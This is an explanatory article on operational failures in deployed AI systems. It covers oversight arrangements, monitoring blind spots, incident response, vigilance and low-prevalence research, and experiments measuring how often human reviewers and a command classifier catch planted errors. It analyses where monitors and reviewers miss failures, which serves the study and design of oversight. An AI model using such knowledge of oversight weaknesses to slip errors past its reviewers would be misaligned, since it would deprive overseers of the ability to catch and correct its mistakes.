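# Operational failures in AI deployment: human oversight, monitoring, incident response and user training

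## What counts as an operational failure

An operational failure is harm, or near harm, that arises from how an organisation runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system while the model performs about as well as its tests showed. It can happen when a reviewer approves a bad output, for example, or when a warning goes to an employee who left last year. Every AI system makes some mistakes, and its developers usually estimate how many before anyone relies on it. The organisation then adds people and software that should find and correct the mistakes.

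Two organisations usually share the work of running an AI system. The provider supplies the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, borrow both terms from the European Union's AI Act because they find them useful outside the law too. Either party can run a system badly, for example if the provider changes a model without warning its customers or the deployer gives its reviewers no time to read the system's output.

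### Model failures and operational failures

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to handle 10,000 claims a week. The system gets 2% of them wrong, paying claims that the policy excludes or refusing claims that it covers, and the insurer knew this rate from tests before launch. A review team reads some of the decisions and can reverse them. The insurer also has a monitor, which is software that watches a running system and raises an alert when a measured value, such as the share of refusals, crosses a limit. The team and the monitor are both safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm. The insurer also keeps a risk register, which lists each risk with its rating, its safeguards and the person responsible for it.

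If a wet winter brings a kind of flood claim that the tests never included, and the error rate rises above 2%, the model is doing worse than its tests showed, so this is a model failure. The cause is drift, a change over time in inputs or conditions that makes a system less accurate than it was in testing. Testing cannot rule this out. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that developers mostly test in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026).

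In an operational failure at the same insurer, the model still errs at the expected rate of 2%, but its wrong refusals reach policyholders because reviewers approve them or because nobody reads the complaints. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tools for running online services, defines an error as an incorrect state inside a system and a failure as a departure of the delivered service from its specification. By these definitions, a wrong refusal is only an error if a reviewer reverses it before the letter goes out, but it becomes a failure if the letter reaches the policyholder.

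*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives the closest published definition of an operational failure. It sorts the failures of systems built on language models into six classes, one of which, "operational", covers monitoring, written instructions for known problems, and the routes by which a warning reaches someone who can act. The model may work correctly while, in Bajaj's phrase, "the operational envelope has failed". The definition is more useful than the accompanying counts. Of the 50 incidents behind the scheme, 14 are composites that Bajaj assembled from anonymised company cases. The paper also contradicts itself on how visible operational failures are, since the abstract describes them all as silent and the later definition describes them as only slow to surface.

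Other writers define "operational" differently. Rao and colleagues use "operational monitoring" more narrowly, to mean tracking infrastructure and whether the service stays available and consistent. The web essay *Extending AI Failure Modes* uses "operational" more broadly, to include poor testing and poor requirements analysis before launch.

A more serious objection than loose vocabulary is that most incidents mix the two kinds of failure. The same essay describes AI failures as typically a chain reaction. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists unclear escalation, weak control over changes and other organisational conditions among the factors that determine whether a technical fault stays contained, and treats any one cause as likely to contribute to failures at several levels. The insurer's flood claims fit this description. Drift raised the error rate, but if no monitor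 tracked errors on flood claims and no reviewer knew to look for them, the harm that followed was partly operational.

The objection is right about incidents, but it has less force when the distinction is applied to the causes within an incident. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the chain on which an operator could have acted, and they allow more than one. This definition links each cause to someone who could have changed it, and so to a remedy. For example, an insurer that rents its model cannot retrain it, but can decide how many claims its reviewers read and what they look for. If the review is careless, buying a more accurate model will reduce errors but won't make the review more careful.

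Bajaj illustrates this with three cases in which a user would see the same thing, a wrong answer. In the first, a model invents a legal citation, and the remedy is to check it against a legal database before anyone files the document. In the second, the model repeats an outdated regulation because its document index is stale, and somebody has to refresh the index. In the third, the provider has updated the model without notice, and the deployer needs a monitor that compares today's outputs with last month's. In a real case, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of a step that checked the chatbot's answer against the actual policy before it reached the customer.

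An organisation must measure a model's errors in live use to know whether the model still performs as it did in testing. This requires correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers, found that such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist. An organisation may therefore see the harm well before it can tell which kind of failure caused it.

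### Four operational failures

Lapsed oversight is the most familiar of the four. Human oversight means people watching, checking and, where needed, correcting or stopping an AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist that oversight is a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight lapses when those people stay in their posts but stop checking. For example, a radiologist whose hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans might sign an all-clear report without opening the image.

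Two tendencies rooted in the limits of human attention make this more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act's oversight rules include staying alert to this bias. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, almost all of them harmless. A hospital can find out how far attention has slipped by using seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real cases to see whether checkers find them. The results help estimate the catch rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer or monitor detects.

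A monitoring blind spot exists where no monitor measures the thing that goes wrong. Bajaj gives a composite example from several companies, in which a system begins to write longer answers that fill up storage and slow the service. Nobody has set an alert for answer length, so the team learns of the change three weeks later from a backlog of support tickets. The answers in this example are all valid, but the same gap can produce a silent failure, in which the system keeps running and raises no alert while its output is wrong. Monitors can also raise a false alarm, which is an alert when nothing is wrong.

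A response gap occurs when an organisation receives a warning but does too little or acts too late. *Extending AI Failure Modes* describes a typical case in which a monitor detects early signs of drift, but nobody has decided whether the technical team or the risk committee should act, so neither does until the company breaks a rule or damages its reputation. The essay is one practitioner's account, but participants in the NIST workshops had the same complaint. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) attributes the problem to unclear accountability, because written recovery procedures do not start properly when no unit is clearly responsible for an incident.

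The remaining failure is leaving users untrained when they act on a system's output in their own work, often with no one reviewing it. In 2023 a New York attorney filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. A search in a legal database would have exposed them, but a user who does not know that a chatbot can invent a plausible citation has little reason to run that search. Bajaj instead classes the case as a missing verification step between the model and the court. The remedy would then be a check that does not depend on what lawyers know, rather than training. Written rules alone seem a weak substitute for either. According to *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, gaps in staff knowledge keep an organisation's policy commitments from becoming everyday practice.

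### Three arrangements of oversight

The way oversight fails depends partly on how the organisation has arranged it. In the strictest arrangement, usually called "human in the loop", no decision takes effect until a person approves it. Baum and Laux compare that person to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without them. The insurer would have this arrangement if a reviewer had to sign every refusal before it took effect.

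Alternatively, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong, as when a safety operator monitors a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. This is commonly called "human on the loop", and Baum and Laux compare the person to a switch. Unlike a system with a gate, which stops if the reviewer is absent, this one carries on. The difference can look trivial on a screen, where the gated system has an "approve" button and this one has a "cancel" button with a countdown beside it.

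The third arrangement is a review of overall results. Someone reads logs each day or audits a sample each week, then changes settings, instructions or the model itself. The review comes too late to change the decisions it covers and can only improve later ones. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and give the example of a designer who looks for drift across many cases and eventually retrains the system. In live watching, the person can still stop the decision, however much time has passed. If an insurer holds its refusals until a Friday check, the checker can still stop them, so the check is not a review of this third kind.

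A single person may work under several arrangements at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which makes the driver a gate. The same car chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, so for routing the driver is a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, so the driver can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux treat such advance limits as a further form of control.

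Scholars disagree about which arrangement protects people best. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows EU guidance from 2019, recommends a human in the loop for high and medium risks and a human on the loop for low ones. Baum and Laux nearly reverse this. They read the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems as requiring someone outside the chain of decisions who is prepared and able to intervene. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop but provides no oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same distinction. The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how often clerks behave this way, but it explains why a log full of approvals is poor evidence of oversight.

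### The stages of incident response

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it almost did. Definitions vary on whether near misses count as incidents at all, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found when they compared databases and laws. Once something has gone wrong, the organisation's response runs through five stages:

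1. Detect: a monitor, an employee or a customer notices that something is wrong.
2. Assign: someone judges how serious it is and gives it to a team. Engineers call this triage.
3. Diagnose: the team works out what happened and why.
4. Mitigate: the team stops the harm and restores normal service.
5. Learn: the organisation changes a monitor, a test or an instruction so that the next such event is easier to handle.

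The first four stages are standard in large cloud companies. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes them at Microsoft, and *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) lists the same four. Zhao and colleagues add learning and split diagnosis into finding where the fault lies and explaining how it caused the trouble. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) groups the work into detecting, responding and recovering. It advises organisations to share lessons as they emerge, since recovery can now take weeks or months, and lets them choose whichever model suits them.

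Real responses depart from the order of the list. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues report, an incident may pass between teams before it reaches the right one, and engineers often begin to mitigate while they are still diagnosing. Acting early risks easing the symptoms without removing the fault. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new version fails to release memory. Restarting a server helps but leaves the fault in place. Going back to the old version removes the fault, but recovery is complete only when the backlog has also cleared. The insurer's equivalent of that backlog is the wrong refusals policyholders have already received, and someone has to reopen those claims even after the system is deciding new ones properly.

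Time to detect is how long a failure runs before anyone notices it, and time to mitigate is how long it then takes to stop the harm. *FixItFlow* (2026), a study of incidents at Microsoft, measures time to mitigate from detection to resolution. Because the count starts at detection, a team can truthfully report a time to mitigate of two hours for a failure that had already run for two months.

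## Why reviewers and monitors miss failures

A failure can run for two months only if the people and software meant to notice it all miss it. How much gets past them depends first on their catch rate, the share of errors they catch. Suppose the fictional insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a week, 200 of them wrongly, and reviewers read every claim. If the reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions, 80 get through. If they catch 15%, 170 get through. At three minutes a claim, the reading takes 500 staff hours a week in both cases, so the insurer cannot tell its catch rate from its payroll.

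A reviewer at this pace reads 20 claims an hour and comes across a wrong one about every two and a half hours. Much of the theory about people who supervise machines is about what happens to their attention between errors.

### Watching for something rare

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of process plants and flight decks automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include watching the automatic system for failures. She called this monitoring "an impossible task" because a computer applying fixed rules works faster and weighs more factors than a person, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is odd to rely on that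 judgement to decide when the computer is wrong.

That last step of the argument is weaker for many AI systems than for a chemical plant, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two. The argument applies better when the reviewer would have to redo the whole decision, such as a refusal based on a long medical file.

As Bainbridge pointed out, knowledge of a process develops through use and fades without it, so people who only watch gradually lose the ability to step in. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. The insurer would be in the same position if its best reviewers were people who used to decide claims themselves. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training,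 because operators seldom have to intervene.

She also drew on research into vigilance, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals during a long watch. The research began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers looking for U-boats missed more the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a simulated radar display. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the accuracy of Mackworth's subjects fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

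Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the much stronger claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A decline of 10% could be disastrous in a control room where only one signal matters. At the insurer, it would reduce a catch rate of 60% to 50% or a little more, still far above 15%. Some tasks hardly show the decline. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and missed many signals, but barely more at the end than at the start.

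*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth also tested remedies. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling reviewers to be careful should therefore achieve little.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) that psychologists still disagree about why the decline happens. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from its background (a loss of sensitivity), or they may start to demand stronger evidence before they report anything (a stricter criterion). Klein and Feltmate discuss a third possibility, that observers stop looking for a while, but this is hard to separate from the other two in the data.

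The insurer would need to know whether its reviewers' criterion for flagging claims has become too strict or they have stopped looking. If the criterion is too strict, reviewers can catch more errors by flagging more doubtful claims, but this adds a lot of rechecking because 9,800 of the 10,000 claims are sound. Each extra percentage point of false alarms means 98 more sound claims to recheck, while each extra point of catch rate finds only two more wrong ones. If reviewers have stopped looking, a break is the more promising remedy.

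Vigilance research applies best to the human on the loop, who watches a dashboard and seldom has to act. The work of a reviewer who must sign every claim is closer to visual search, in which people examine one image after another at their own pace and give an answer for each. They still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in 50% of images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

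This is known in psychology as the low-prevalence effect, and it means that making a model more accurate improves safety less than the drop in its error rate suggests. At Wolfe's rates, searchers looking through 10,000 images would miss 160 targets if there were 1,000 and 30 if there were 100, so when targets become ten times rarer, misses become only about five times rarer. Searchers do even worse when targets are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a game in which players searched for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

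Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases were positive, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, which suggests those tumours were visible on the images.

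Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since the six readers knew that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They concede that the ideal experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses to drifting attention. If that holds for professionals, the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decline may share a cause.

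The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower answers. Detection of rare targets improved only when they added bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and false alarms rose as well, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a permanent version of this remedy. Volunteers searched for a target that was present in 4% of images, and seeded targets raised the overall share to 44%. In the first experiment, with letters as targets, seeding increased the time people spent on an image before declaring it empty from 13.5 to about 23 seconds. In both experiments, people found more real targets but raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe saw no convincing gain in sensitivity over having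 two people read each image, and advised against a clinical trial.

To reach 44%, the insurer would have to add 7,500 fake wrong claims a week, which would take 375 more staff hours. The fakes would also have to resemble the errors that matter. Chen and Howe cite an earlier baggage experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of the images, but searchers missed the rare gun as often as before. Seeding a few errors to measure the catch rate, as Evans and colleagues did, takes far less staff time than seeding enough to improve it.

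Besides rarity and boredom, complacency can explain why reviewers miss failures. In this literature, complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This suggests that extra duties should make the checking worse. Vigilance research gives some reason to expect the opposite, since a complex task or an interruption can keep a watcher alert. An insurer that also asks its reviewers to answer the telephone could be helping or harming their checking, and the theories alone are not enough to predict which.

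### Alerts that are mostly false

People are so poor at watching for rare faults that Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms to do it. But she saw that this raises the question of who notices when the alarm system fails. She added that requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even a monitor that works properly can be hard to use when errors are rare. Suppose the insurer's monitor catches 90% of wrong decisions and raises false alarms on 5% of sound ones. Each week it flags 180 of the 200 wrong claims and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, so 27% of its 670 alerts are real. Most alerts are false because sound claims outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1.

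As the model improves, a larger share of the monitor's alerts are false. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, the same monitor would flag 18 wrong claims and 499 correct ones, so only 3.5% of its alerts would be real. A team that has learned that alerts are usually false may give the real ones less attention.

The monitor still cuts reading time from 500 hours a week to 33.5, because reviewers read only the 670 flagged claims. If they recognise 60% of the wrong claims among these, they stop 108 and let 72 through. The monitor misses another 20, so 92 get through in total, slightly more than the 80 that get through when people read everything. However, wrong claims now make up 27% of what the reviewers see instead of 2%, and research on rare targets suggests that reviewers should therefore catch a larger share. If they catch 80%, the total falls to 56.

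All this assumes that an error leaves a trace the monitor can measure. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Generated text and code often fail without obvious signs. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, found that participants readily identified visible failures but often missed silent defects while feeling confident.

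### Accidents in whole organisations

Studies of attention explain why one reviewer misses an error. Organisations usually respond to such misses by adding another reviewer or alert, and theories of accidents differ on how much this helps.

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each safeguard has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice, that open and close at random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that harm occurs when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors or violations by front-line workers. Others are latent failures, which *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes as managerial matters such as poor decisions or flawed technology. At the insurer, a reviewer who skims a refusal commits an active failure, and a quota of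 20 claims an hour is a latent one.

Reason's own category of latent failures gives grounds to doubt that the holes in his Swiss cheese model open independently. A manager's quota hurries the second reviewer as much as the first, so one decision can open a hole in both slices. Another slice would always help if the holes opened at random and independently, but it may not help when they share a cause.

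Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, as summarised in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), is more pessimistic. It holds that small failures can be expected to combine into accidents in systems with both interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tight coupling, where one step quickly triggers the next. Popchanovska and colleagues think AI in office workflows can have both properties, since an output may pass through several automated steps into a decision that is hard to reverse.

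Under Perrow's theory, a new safeguard is also a new part that can interact with the rest of the system. Suppose the insurer's monitor halts all refusals whenever the share of claims refused crosses a limit. After a storm that share jumps, thousands of claims pile up, and a manager clears the backlog by approving it in bulk. The monitor worked as designed but caused a different failure. The theory suggests adding slack, such as a day's delay before any refusal letter goes out, rather than more checks. But it gives no way to calculate whether a particular safeguard prevents more accidents than it causes.

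Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced a control-based model of accidents, STAMP, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as a hierarchy in which regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations and operators constrain the technical process. Instructions pass down the hierarchy and feedback passes up. An accident happens when a safety constraint is missing or nobody enforces it, or when feedback is absent, wrong or late.

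Accidents of this sort can happen even when every part works. At the insurer, reviewers might correctly reverse each wrongly refused flood claim they see, and the complaints desk might correctly answer each letter, while nobody tells the managers that flood claims are being wrongly refused. The safety engineer Erik Hollnagel makes a similar point with a different method. In his method, harm comes from ordinary variations in several steps that happen to reinforce each other.

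In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) also objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, because methods built on such chains have trouble including software errors, complex human decisions and organisational risks. Psych Safety's summary of her earlier paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, adds that where an investigator stops tracing the chain is a choice, "and usually a convenient one". The objection applies to Zhao and colleagues' definition of a root cause as the earliest condition on which an operator could have acted. An investigator using this definition will tend to stop at the operators, even if a manager set the quota.

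In Leveson's view, a second reviewer is useful if they can stop a decision and if someone upstream learns what the review found. Her model helps investigators raise questions about these conditions, but it helps less with ranking the answers, because some missing feedback can be found after almost any accident.

### How much a second check adds

Much of the disagreement about layers depends on whether two checks miss the same errors. If each misses 30% and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and 18 of the 200 wrong claims get through each week.

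Now suppose half the errors are hard to catch and half are easy. A hard error might be a refusal that misreads an obscure exclusion, and an easy one might be a payment to someone whose policy has expired. Each check misses 55% of the hard errors and 5% of the easy ones, which still averages 30%. Together the two checks miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of the hard errors and 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the easy ones. Overall they miss about 15% of errors, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

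| Number of checks | Missed if all errors are equally hard | Missed if half are hard and half easy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% (60 claims a week) | 30% (60 claims a week) |
| Two | 9% (18) | 15% (about 30) |
| Three | 2.7% (about 5) | 8.3% (about 17) |

When some errors are harder to catch than others, three checks do little better than two would if all errors were equally hard. The share of errors that two such checks both miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across cases, which here is 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525, or about 15%. The more the errors differ in difficulty, the less a second check of the same kind adds. An insurer that tested each check separately would measure a 30% miss rate for each and could easily expect the two together to miss only 9%.

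There is evidence that human checkers tend to miss the same errors. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it as well. This may be because some cases are hard, or because both people work under the same conditions. The seven cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic but all found in the laboratory suggest that conditions can matter a lot. A useful second check would therefore differ from the first in what it examines or in how often the cases it examines contain errors. For example, an automated rule that compares each payment with the policy's expiry date is not subject to lapses of attention, but it cannot detect a misread exclusion.

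The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't relax because a colleague is checking too. If each reviewer missed 60% of errors instead of 30%, two independent reviewers would miss 36%, which is worse than one careful person. Bainbridge noted that people who do not know which tasks a computer is handling face the same trouble as teams without a clear division of responsibility. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. These examples support Perrow's suspicion of extra layers, but they do not show that layers usually backfire. Even the overlapping checks in the table halve the wrong claims that get through.

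### How delay multiplies the harm

A catch rate determines how many errors get through each week, and the total harm also depends on how many weeks the failure lasts. With the number of cases given per week and both times in weeks, a simple estimate is:

harm = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × (time to detect + time to mitigate)

For the insurer with a 60% catch rate, three weeks to detect the failure and one to mitigate it, this gives 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 4, or 320 wrong claims. Cutting detection from three weeks to one would halve the total to 160. Raising the catch rate to 80% would have the same effect, but may be much harder because the low-prevalence effect is so hard to overcome. A risk rating that only multiplies likelihood by severity would not show the value of faster detection, because it has no term for time.

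The formula assumes that every wrong claim is equally harmful and that the rates stay constant, and neither is likely. More seriously, it treats catch rate and delay as independent, although managers rely partly on reviewers' corrections to notice that something is wrong. If the catch rate drops from 60% to 15%, corrections fall from 120 a week to 30, and a manager might conclude that the model has improved. With the delay unchanged, the harm would roughly double, from 320 wrong claims to 680. If the misleading figures also delayed detection from three weeks to seven, the total would reach 1,360.

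## Experiments on people checking AI output

Experimenters who planted errors in AI output have mostly measured low catch rates, but the rates range from about 5% to more than half, so what the participants had to do matters a good deal.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands as it works. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that most individual and team plans would by default use a classifier instead, which is software that checks each command and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

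A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study and had them work in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring.

Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The announcement does not mention whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. Approval fatigue could explain the fall, but testers who got through 50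 prompts before meeting the command may also have been faster clickers from the start.

Anthropic was justifying a product change, and the test suited the product because it used clearly dangerous commands, which the classifier is built to block. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a company's database. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, even though a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

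The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. So the testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

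### Finding defects in finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers more opportunity to check code than a permission prompt, which gives a person a few seconds to check one line. Each programmer completed six short Python programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code, and could read, run and edit that code for as long as they liked. In each round of three tasks, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automated checks supplied with the task, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

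Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, so feedback, practice or both may explain the improvement. One participant failed a task that had seemed fine, suspected a trap, and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Reviewers in ordinary work seldom learn so quickly what they missed.

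The researchers also identified where checking failed. In one task the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 attempts, but only 35 attempts produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. In the second round, participants checked about as often but chose better-targeted checks. A manager who counts a reviewer's checks would therefore learn little about how many errors the reviewer catches.

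Participants' confidence was no better a guide, as they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Time was a better one. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. Skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference.

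A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and caution is warranted because over the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% by task, so a different set could have given quite a different average.

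A better display might help people who struggle to find the evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested one with 12 employees of a large technology firm, who judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The new display listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds with the new display, instead of 271. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance with 12 people.

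Worryingly, when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement raised confidence. They had based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the display showed a tick beside it.

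### Following wrong advice

In many jobs, a person makes the decision and an AI system advises. Some of the clearest experiments on what happens when the advice is wrong come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

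The radiologists, at every level of experience, did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted that the researchers did not measure the radiologists' performance without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping as well as from wrong ones misleading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the system was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings.

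*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later experiment, made the missing comparison by having nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI findings falsely marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. The table lists these false findings alongside the mammography results.

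| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each brain-scan percentage rests on just 30 readings, but the pattern is similar, with false findings swaying the least experienced readers most. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found the same among 20 trainee radiologists who read written reports of invented breast cases. Junior trainees chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was right, but in 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior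 trainees' results hardly differed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. Experience helps, but given the mammography results, an organisation has no reason to treat it as sufficient.

People can also miss problems because an AI did not flag them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors. If the effect is real, reviewers at an insurer that uses AI to flag doubtful claims may check the unflagged ones less carefully.

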